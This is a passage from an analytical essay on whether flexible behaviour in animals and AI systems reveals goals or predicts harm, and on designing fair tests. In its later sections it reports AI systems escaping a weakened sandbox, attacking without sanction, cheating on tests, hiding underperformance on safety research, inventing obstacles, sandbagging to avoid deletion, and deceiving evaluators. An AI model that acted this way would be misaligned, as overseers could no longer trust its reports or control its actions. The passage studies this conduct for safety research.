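Weaker assumptions make prediction even harder. If the AI's estimates of the training data can be slightly wrong, the minimum gaps in one version of the example fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a substitute for recovery, present in at least 90 percent of cases where patients recover. The minimum gaps are then at least −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery, both gaps could be as low as −1, so the observer can learn nothing from the data about which treatment the AI will choose.

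### When watching more shifts helps

The uncertainty in the medical example comes from the 60 percent of patients whom nobody had observed at the fixed blood pressure. Suppose instead that 90 percent of patients in training had that blood pressure, and that B cured 80 percent of them while A cured 40 percent. B's advantage would be 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.36. Even if the AI believed that A would cure all of the remaining 10 percent and B none, it would still prefer B by 0.36 − 0.1, or 0.26. The observer could then rule out A.

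Bellot and colleagues prove that observations from environments where someone has already made part of the change also help. For example, if a new hospital will control both blood pressure and diet, data from a hospital that controls only diet can narrow the range of possible gaps. The AI has to know what the treatments do in that hospital too, because its choices depend on what it believes. If the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any treatment.

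Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the related problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. Some ambiguity always remains, but most of it is harmless. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four places lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. It is harder to rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent could behave in any way.

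The rest of the ambiguity arises because the agent's behavior in one environment may be optimal for several sets of rewards. Observing the agent in a new environment can rule some of them out. Amin and Singh prove that if experimenters can control what every action leads to, a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough to remove this kind of ambiguity, much as twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one of a million possibilities. If experimenters can only choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

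The kind of change therefore matters more than the number of new conditions tested. Testing the agent on thousands of new CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right would reveal less about its goal than testing it on one level with the coin somewhere else.

Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter knows how each environment works. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. When an agent makes a mistake, an observer who assumes optimal behavior may rule out the agent's real goal. Theorems about recovering an agent's world model from its choices have a similar limitation.

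### Whether there is an objective answer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system, and that several descriptions of the system's goals can be equally valid if they all predict its behavior.

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every possible path a score of 0, which Rajcic and Søgaard point out is also the highest score available. Everitt and colleagues' ratio doesn't help, because it becomes 0/0 when actual, random and best possible performance are all equal.

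Behavior can't reveal a goal that a system has no way to pursue. This is a limited objection to the score proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, who treat it as evidence of goal-directedness and say that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a system has no goal. Researchers can also change the conditions, for example by putting cheese in a maze to test whether a mouse seeks it. But the problem matters for safety tests, because an AI agent that can't copy itself to another computer will behave the same whether or not it would like to. Testing for that goal requires giving the agent what looks like an opportunity.

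The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition, and no finite set of observations can rule out every such condition. The CliffWorld agents that scored highly on a narrower goal are a simple example.

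Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. As the number of possible decisions grows, it quickly becomes impractical to work out what each mouse expects the other to do. AI agents that negotiate with people or each other will raise the same difficulty.

They doubt that looking inside a system will solve these problems. In their experiment, classifiers given the weights of up to 1,000 small networks failed to identify which of two tasks each network had learned. Probes of a language model's activity, however, have had more success at locating a goal on a grid.

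People who define goals by flexible pursuit can accept much of this. In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares claims only that an AI that is good at long tasks must be robustly pursuing some target, so he doesn't need to say exactly what it wants. But if any target counts, someone can always find one that fits the AI's behavior afterward. To test the claim, its defenders need to name a target in advance and see whether the AI keeps pursuing it in new conditions.

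The critique suggests that an observer can't establish that a system has a lasting goal just by watching it cope with new conditions. Those who think flexibility shows only competence may welcome this, but it also means they can't use the same observations to show that the system has no such goal.

The critique matters least to people who worry about how a system's goals generalize. They don't need a complete description of the goal, only to know whether the system will follow the intended goal or a particular substitute when the two conflict. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, which is informative even if nobody can say whether its goal was the wall, the right-hand side or the end of the level. Animal researchers can also test some finer distinctions. For example, outcome devaluation can show that a rat was working for a particular food, not just for food in general.

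Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the idea that the existing measures could be useful, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behavior develops in realistic simulations with several agents, but they acknowledge that people may eventually use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

Researchers can also give agents known aims and see whether an observer can recover them. Starace and Soule (2026) did this in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* with agents based on Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model. They gave each agent one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine value systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil." They then trained classifiers on the agents' behavior in more than 10,000 runs through grid worlds. The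 classifiers identified the motivation 98 to 100 percent of the time, but the best one identified the value system only 34 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

The high figure comes from choosing among four very different motivations, which is much easier than identifying an unknown goal. The low figure may partly reflect agents that didn't act on the values they were given. One "chaotic evil" agent reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, and Starace and Soule suspect that the underlying model's safety training causes such choices. The classifiers also did worse on behavior from other language models, even though a separate judge found that those models played their roles about equally well. A classifier calibrated on one model therefore may not work on another.

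## Whether flexibility predicts harm

A warning sign can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers have more accidents, and they don't need to know what those drivers want. Flexible behavior might be a useful warning sign in the same way, even if it can't show what an AI system's goals are. But it would have to be more common among harmful systems than harmless ones, by a large enough margin to act on.

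### Big-brained birds in new places

The nearest thing to an animal test of whether flexibility predicts harm comes from biological invasions. People have released birds outside their native ranges for centuries, and many of those releases failed. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues compared the outcomes of more than 600 introductions and found that species with larger brains for their body size tended to be better at establishing lasting populations. They also looked at how often each species fed in new ways, and concluded that large brains helped by making birds more innovative.

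Later studies had mostly similar results. *Smart Moves* (Amiel and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions of the world. The exception was Australasia, where species with smaller brains did better, perhaps because resources are scarce there and brains use a lot of energy. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol and colleagues, 2007) compared annual death rates among adults of 220 bird species and found lower rates in species with relatively large brains.

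These studies used brain size as a stand-in for flexibility, so it is harder to tell what caused the success. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, studied over 1,200 species and found larger brains in those that live in more variable environments. It is unclear whether these birds evolved large brains after moving into more seasonal regions or already had them.

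Flexibility also doesn't help in every new place. *Nature calls* reports that parrots with relatively large brains are more prone to repetitive behavior in captivity, such as biting the cage bars or pacing the same route. Monk parakeets cope badly with cages, though they are very successful invaders in the wild.

### Pheasants that were slow to switch

Within a single species, the more flexible animals sometimes do worse. In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave hand-reared pheasant chicks reversal tests at about five weeks old. In the first year, the chicks had to learn that mealworms had moved from the wells on one side of a board to those on the other. In the second year, different chicks had to switch from wells with blue borders to wells with green ones. The researchers released the birds at ten weeks, in a place with foxes and no hunting, and those that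 had been slower to switch were more likely to be alive 60 days later.

Of the 154 birds in the analysis, the 76 that survived had been about 30 percent slower to reverse than those that died. In the researchers' model, if a pheasant had an even chance of surviving, a similar one with a reversal score 10 percentage points higher had about a 44 percent chance. Being male predicted death much more strongly than a higher reversal score did.

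The birds lived near feeders that always had grain. Madden and colleagues suggest that a pheasant there may do best by learning where one feeder is and sticking to it, since looking for others exposes it to more predators. The evidence for this is mixed. Birds that reversed quickly had explored more as chicks, but chicks that explored more were no more likely to die, and among the survivors reversal speed didn't predict how many feeders a bird visited.

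There are also two reasons to be cautious about the result itself. The estimates were similar in both years, but when the researchers analyzed each year separately, the effect was statistically significant only in the first. They also measured speed by how much a bird improved between its first 15 choices and its last 15. A bird that noticed the switch almost immediately would have had little room to improve, so it could have counted as slow.

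Results from other species are mixed, even within a single study, and can depend on which behavior is flexible. Lea and colleagues describe research on great cormorants, which dive for fish. Birds whose dives were all about the same length foraged less efficiently, but birds that spent about the same total time underwater in each bout of diving foraged more efficiently.

### Why species and individuals can disagree

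The bird introductions and the pheasants don't contradict each other. Suppose *M* is a species' average flexibility score, *x* is the score of one of its members, and the member's chance of survival in percent is

survival = 10M − 5(x − M)

The first term makes flexible species survive better. The second makes an animal survive worse if it is more flexible than the rest of its species. With made-up scores, two species might look like this:

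| | Least flexible member | Average member | Most flexible member |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Species averaging 4** | Score 3, survival 45% | Score 4, survival 40% | Score 5, survival 35% |
| **Species averaging 6** | Score 5, survival 65% | Score 6, survival 60% | Score 7, survival 55% |

An animal with a flexibility score of 5 has a 35 percent chance of surviving in one species and a 65 percent chance in the other. Someone who knew only that flexible species survive better would choose the wrong animal as the likelier survivor within either species.

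This can happen because species differ in many ways besides flexibility, including what they eat and how long they live. A species might even succeed because its members vary. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* links birds' success in moving into cities both to brain size and to how much members of a species vary in their fear of people. A species with a few bold members can colonize a city even if most of its members avoid cities. Individuals do vary within invasive species. In *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird*, seven grackles took between 70 and 130 trials to reverse a color preference, and an eighth didn't finish.

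The same problem arises when people compare generations of AI models. Newer models are more flexible than older ones, and companies give them more access and more work. The number of harmful incidents could therefore rise with each generation even if, within each generation, the more flexible models were usually safer. Experience with earlier models is still some evidence about newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses it as one argument that a new model is unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what its developers intended, but also lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

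### Settling in is not doing damage

Biologists who study introduced species count an introduction as successful if the population sustains itself, even if it harms nothing in its new country. Harm also doesn't require much flexibility. Zebra mussels, which barely have a brain, have blocked water pipes across much of North America.

Survival studies are even further from the worry about AI, which is that a flexible system might harm others. They test whether flexibility benefits the flexible animal itself. If flexibility did kill some of Madden and colleagues' pheasants, the harm fell on the flexible birds.

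The closest AI counterpart to a species that has established itself in a new environment is probably an agent that starts work at an unfamiliar company and soon learns to use its software, which is what its developers would want. The animal evidence makes it plausible that general problem-solving ability helps in new conditions, but it gives little reason to expect harm from an agent with this ability. We need evidence about AI systems to judge that risk.

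### An unfamiliar and well-defended network

The clearest example of new problem solving in 2026 comes from computer security. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

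The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's security design had been reviewed, so the task had no known solution. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9 also notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, but the change since GPT-5.6 Sol is very large.

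Other tests also found large gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that require planning, adapting and recovering from failures. The average success rate rose from 27 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges using real software and hardware, success at the "hard" level rose from 17 to 39 percent, though neither model solved any at the "elite" level.

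These results are about as strong as evidence of flexibility gets, but they show capability rather than propensity, because testers gave the models the goal and switched off the safeguards that would normally block such requests.

The models could still cause harm by following instructions. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. A criminal could use an unprotected model even if it had no aims of its own. Flexibility predicts this kind of harm, usually called misuse, fairly well, because a model that gets stuck at the first surprise isn't much use to a criminal.

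A model's potential for harm depends on access as well as ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organizations. Without those safeguards, Fable would be much more dangerous in public hands, though its underlying ability would be no greater.

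### When capability and conduct move apart

Testing whether more flexible models also behave worse requires measuring flexibility and behavior in the same models. Two sets of 2026 results allow at least a rough comparison, and they support opposite conclusions.

Among OpenAI's models, capability and bad conduct rose together, so the jump in ability would have correctly predicted worse conduct. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra was also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the security tasks that Irregular and the institute set.

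In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 used resources from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

Mythos 5.2 is almost certainly not a weaker model, so a lack of skill at escaping a weakened sandbox would not explain the drop. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the next version, found that it matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's security tests. Anthropic then announced further improvements in coding and reasoning for Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentary, calls it moderately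 more capable than its predecessor.

Claude Opus 5.5 used outside resources in 3.3 percent of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although it seems to be considerably less capable. In one exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams did with Mythos 5.2's help, and 8.4 days to reproduce what teams did with Opus 5.5's.

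| Comparison | Capability | Unsafe conduct in tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Much higher | More frequent than in earlier OpenAI models |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 | Higher | Down from 39% to 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 higher | About equal |

These three comparisons are enough to reject the idea that unsafe conduct must rise whenever capability does. They are too few to estimate a correlation, and the tests of conduct differed between the two companies. In the Mythos models, greater capability does not seem to have brought a greater propensity for unsafe conduct. But Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested, a suspicion it voiced more often than other recent Claude models did.

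Some evidence suggests that such tests can detect a real problem. During a routine security evaluation by the AI Security Institute, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and the institute later examined why Mythos 5 had behaved that way. Mythos 5 was also the model with the 39 percent rate. By the start of September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in security evaluations.

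Nor is 3.1 percent a small number for a system that gets many chances. If each chance were independent and the rate stayed the same, a model would use outside resources at least once in 100 chances with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Mythos 5 would reach about that probability after seven chances. Ordinary work probably offers far fewer such chances than a sandbox with deliberate holes, so these figures don't predict how often either model would misbehave when working for a customer.

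Better conduct can also fail to make up for greater ability. The chance that a given opportunity ends in damage is roughly

P(damage) = P(system tries) × P(attempt succeeds)

Suppose an older model attempts harm on 39 percent of its opportunities and succeeds in 2 percent of those attempts, while a newer one attempts it on 3.1 percent and succeeds in half. The success rates are invented. The older model then does damage on 0.8 percent of its opportunities and the newer one on 1.6 percent, so the newer model is about twice as dangerous even though it tries far less often. Flexibility mostly affects the success rate, making a harmful attempt more likely to work without making the attempt more likely.

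The same action can count as both flexibility and misconduct. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. A model that gets past a problem by breaking the rules of the test has, in one sense, innovated. Researchers might well credit a grackle with innovation if it got its food by opening the experimenter's bag. A flexibility score may therefore already include some misconduct, and a correlation between the two could come partly from counting the same actions twice.

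### When the fault looks like poor work

Harmful conduct doesn't always look resourceful. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. After staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, researchers gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. It completed about 16 percent of the graded items in the tasks described as capabilities research and about 10 percent in those described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

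The model's score fell by more than a third on the safety tasks, and since the work was otherwise the same, the fall reflected a choice of some kind. A tester who saw only those tasks would have underestimated what the model could do and might therefore have thought it harmless. In the table of competence and aim, the model would have seemed to belong with the agents that get stuck.

The gap was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching other models to avoid monitoring. So the main fault was concealment, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

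OpenAI also based its decision to shelve another model on conduct. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably about as capable as the Astra models before and after it. If so, a test of flexibility would not have shown which of them to hold back.

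### What a test result should do to a probability

How much a sign like flexibility should worry people depends on how common it is among dangerous systems, how common it is among safe ones, and how common dangerous systems are overall. Nobody has measured these rates.

Suppose 10 percent of AI systems are dangerous. Flexible behavior appears in 95 percent of the dangerous systems and 80 percent of the safe ones. There is also a test of conduct, which might check whether a system stays within its permissions when breaking them would help it finish a task. Safe systems pass this test 95 percent of the time, and dangerous ones fail it 60 percent of the time. For 1,000 systems, that gives:

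| Result | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Chance that a system with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 95 | 720 | 12% |
| Not flexible | 5 | 180 | 3% |
| Fails the conduct test | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Passes the conduct test | 40 | 855 | 4% |

Seeing flexibility hardly changes anything, since the chance of danger rises from 10 percent to about 12. The reason is easiest to see in Bayes' rule written with odds:

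odds after = odds before × P(sign | dangerous) / P(sign | safe)

The odds that a system is dangerous are 1 to 9 before the test. Showing flexibility multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so they barely change. Failing the conduct test multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. The flexibility test finds more of the dangerous systems, 95 out of 100 compared with 60, but it also flags 720 safe ones.

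Not seeing flexibility is more informative, because it lowers the estimated chance of danger to about 3 percent. This matches the intuition that a system that can't cope with anything new is unlikely to take over a company's network. But it only helps with systems that fail to cope, and few leading models will fail if they keep improving as they did in 2026.

It also assumes that dangerous systems can't hide their flexibility, which is less plausible after OpenAI's report. Suppose a quarter of the dangerous systems that could cope with new conditions pretended they couldn't. About 29 of the 100 dangerous systems would then look inflexible, along with 180 safe ones. A system that failed to cope would have about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, so failure would be slight evidence of danger instead of safety. If about one in six hid their ability, failure would not be evidence of either.

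### Which numbers people would dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object first to the 10 percent starting estimate. Someone who starts at 90 percent ends up at about 91 after seeing flexibility, so they hardly need the test. They could also object that 80 percent of safe systems would pass only because the test is too easy. If "flexible" meant completing very long projects against determined opposition, perhaps only 10 percent of safe systems would pass. If dangerous systems still passed 95 percent of the time, a pass would then raise the chance of danger from 10 percent to 51 percent. But Carlsmith disagrees with them about whether safe systems can do such work, so this calculation can't settle the argument.

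People who think flexibility shows only competence would expect it to be equally common in dangerous and safe systems. If 95 percent of each group is flexible, seeing flexibility leaves the chance of danger unchanged at 10 percent. The results from Anthropic's models fit this view better than the results from OpenAI's.

People who worry about goal misgeneralization would doubt the 60 percent figure. For example, a conduct test would catch the CoinRun agent only if somebody had moved the coin. If dangerous systems failed the conduct test no more often than safe ones, the chance that a system is dangerous would still be 10 percent after it failed.

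The result can reverse if "dangerous" includes systems likely to cause serious accidents because they can't cope with new conditions, as people worried about such systems would want. Suppose only 60 percent of dangerous systems are flexible under this definition. Seeing flexibility then lowers the chance that a system is dangerous to about 8 percent, and not seeing it raises the chance to about 18 percent. An engineer choosing a system to run a power plant might reasonably use numbers like these, while someone worried about a hidden goal would use the earlier ones.

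Researchers who doubt that flexibility is a single trait would ask which test produced the 95 and 80 percent pass rates. They would also warn against adding up the results of several tests. If a system passed ten tests with those rates, and the tests were independent among dangerous systems and among safe ones, the chance of danger would rise from 10 to about 38 percent. If all ten mostly measured general capability, the chance would stay close to 12 percent. Brown and colleagues found a strong correlation between an adaptability test and success at software repairs, which suggests that real tests would overlap a good deal.

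If the numbers are close to the original ones, flexible behavior is too common among safe systems to identify dangerous ones. It is more useful for deciding which systems need careful tests of conduct, because a flexible system can do more damage if it behaves badly. OpenAI uses capability in roughly this way. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to be able to devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't cover whether the model would do so unasked. When early tests of Astra couldn't rule out that it had reached this level, the company expanded its testing of the model's safeguards and security controls.

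## How to design fair comparisons

A test can help decide between the main views only if they predict different results on it. Watching a system solve a new problem isn't enough, because everyone expects a capable system to do that. If the test compares several systems, any differences in their scores must come from the systems themselves, not from the test suiting some of them better. Researchers who compare animal species faced this problem long before AI developers did.

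### One test for 36 species

In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 567 animals of 36 species two tasks, which Beran (2015) describes in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In the *cylinder task*, an animal learned to get food out of an opaque tube by reaching in at the side. The researchers then swapped in a transparent tube, and an animal that reached straight for the visible food hit the wall and failed the trial. In the *A-not-B task*, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it to another. Searching in the old place counted as an error.

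Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the great apes scored highest. But only seven of the species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table compares their birds with some of the earlier species.

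| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Gray wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

The 2014 finding that species with larger brains have better self-control does not hold when birds and mammals are compared together. Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, though their brains are about one percent of the size. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* adds a small songbird to the exceptions. Among birds alone, species with larger brains still tended to do better. Ravens and chimpanzees both had perfect scores, so the task was too easy to show whether their self-control differs.

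Kabadayi and colleagues also obtained the trial-by-trial results for the seven original bird species. Four improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning about the tube. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had all lived with transparent objects since they were young. The tube may therefore have tested self-control in ravens but knowledge of transparent surfaces in sparrows. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the same doubt about whether parrots score low because of poor self-control or because of the task.

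The A-not-B task had a scoring problem. Each animal had only one test trial, with three containers, and the middle one never held food. As Kabadayi and colleagues understand it, choosing the middle container counted as a failure of self-control, even though it didn't repeat an old habit. An animal that guesses among all three containers is right a third of the time, but if it ignores the middle one, it is right half the time. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyzed the scores and found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on either assumption. If the animals did ignore the middle container, the scores strongly suggest that the non-primates kept going back to the old place. Whether the same data look like guessing or a stubborn habit therefore depends on the chance level researchers assume.

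### What equal treatment means for AI systems

Researchers can treat animals equally by giving them all the same tube or by first letting them all get used to transparent surfaces. The second approach probably tests self-control better. AI testers face this choice mostly over the scaffold (also called a *harness*), the software around the model.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter," which preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

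The latest scores, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from the organizers' December results, show the same gap:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think Gemini copes badly with unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar case. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. A model that loses its reasoning between moves may look inflexible for much the same reason that a bird new to transparent surfaces looks impulsive.

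Which harness is fair depends on what the tester wants to know. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it keeps everything else the same. Someone worried about danger should care more about the higher score, whichever harness produced it, since a person who wants the most from a model will use whatever software helps it. Testers should publish both scores and the version of the test, because scoring can change. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

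Comparisons also need limits on time, money and attempts, but nobody can equalize all three at once. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort, at a cost of $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7 percent for $26,098, because it finished the games in fewer moves. Two systems with the same effort setting may therefore have very different budgets. Reporting scores at several levels of spending is safer than choosing one level and assuming it makes the comparison equal.

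The format of the questions can matter just as much. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 language models. One specification produces both the web page people see and the prompt a model receives, and a researcher compares the converted version with the original. To check the conversion, the team had 521 people redo 15 of the experiments. The new human averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 on the same experiments, so a faulty conversion is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the model and people.

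CogGym measures how closely models resemble people, not how flexible they are. It also can't yet run experiments in which what happens next depends on the previous answer, which rules out reversal learning. The Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena where an agent looks for food among walls, ramps and see-through barriers, allows such tests. In 2022, Voudouris, Cheke and others compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents there. The children and the agents were about equally good at simple navigation, but the children did much better at detours and at keeping track of hidden food. Those agents are far behind today's. The children also had years of experience with solid objects, so the comparison has the same weakness as the transparent tube test.

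Some systems are too different to compare on the same task. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) gives the example of a swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images. It suggests testing each on work that suits it and then comparing their profiles of abilities, much as a biologist might compare a crow with an octopus. The tester also has to decide whether the subject is one drone or the whole swarm, because a swarm can do things that no single drone can.

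### Name the trait and its rivals

Besides fair conditions, a comparison needs a task for which the competing explanations predict different behavior. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) argue in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that researchers should change an AI agent's situation and study how it acts, instead of only scoring its results. The following design does this with an agent that orders spare parts for a repair shop from a supplier's website. One day the website stops accepting orders.

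The trait is the ability to find another permitted way to get a part when the usual way fails. There are at least four explanations for an agent that does so:

- It has a lasting goal of getting the part.
- It applies a general skill to whatever the manager currently wants.
- It has learned a substitute goal, such as closing every open order.
- It has a stock of ready-made responses, one of which happens to fit.

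Testers who skip this step tend to give the trait a grander name than the task justifies. Self-control usually means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. Kabadayi and colleagues agree with Beran that MacLean's tasks tested a simpler ability in animals, holding back a movement.

### Change one thing and hold the difficulty constant

Here the tester changes only what happens when the agent submits an order on the website, and keeps the parts, instructions and screen layout the same. Wibowo and colleagues warn against claiming general robustness from one kind of change. None of the studies they reviewed had tested a change in what the agent observes or in how its policy runs.

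The other route, an emailed order form, also has to be about as easy as the website. Otherwise a lower score might only mean that the form is harder to use. A tester can check this by having some copies of the agent use the form from the beginning. Suppose the agent places 90 percent of orders correctly when it uses the website throughout and 89 percent when it uses the form throughout. If it places 76 percent correctly when it has to switch from one to the other partway through, the drop comes from switching.

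Neither baseline should be close to 0 or 100 percent. If every system scores 100 percent, the test can't distinguish between them, as happened with ravens and chimpanzees on the cylinder task.

### Check that the condition is new to the system

A language model has probably read about many broken supplier websites, so the scenario itself is unlikely to be new to it. To make the details new, the tester can use a program to invent the companies, parts and forms after the model's training has ended, and keep them private. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *MACHINE PSYCHOMETRICS* that a popular test may begin to measure familiarity with the test once developers start training for it.

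In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a program on open-world novelty. Some teams invented changes to games and simulated worlds, while others built agents without being told what the changes would be. The evaluators looked at both whether an agent noticed a change and how it performed afterward.

Testers can also look for signs that a model recognizes the material. Wu and colleagues asked models to name the paper behind each experiment, without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175. The researchers also checked whether each of three models matched human answers better on experiments where its guess was closer to the paper's title, and found no significant link. This is reassuring, but a model can learn from a paper without being able to name it.

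A more direct check keeps the familiar story but changes its structure. In the puzzle about taking a robot, a cat and a battery across a canal, the tester could say that the boat holds all three at once. A model that still proposes several crossings is probably repeating the solution to the original puzzle.

### Measure the component abilities

An agent that keeps trying the broken website may be inflexible, or it may not have understood the error message. To switch, it has to notice the failure, find the other route, carry over the details of the order and fill in the form. The tester should test each ability alone. Suppose the agent manages each one 95 percent of the time. If the four are independent and switching takes nothing else, it should succeed in

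0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or 81 percent of runs. The observed 76 percent is close enough to be chance with 100 runs, so there would be little left for a separate trait of flexibility to explain. A score of 40 percent would be much more interesting. Goal-directedness ratios need the same kind of measurement to estimate what a system could do with full effort.

These small tests can reveal too much, for example by mentioning the form to an agent that would never have looked for it. An agent may also underperform on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers internally and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

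### Withdraw the goal

So far, the test can't show whose aim the agent is using its skill to pursue. To find out, the tester combines the broken website with a version of outcome devaluation, in which the manager cancels some of the orders.

| | The order stands | The manager cancels the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Website works** | Ordinary work | An agent with a habit may order anyway |
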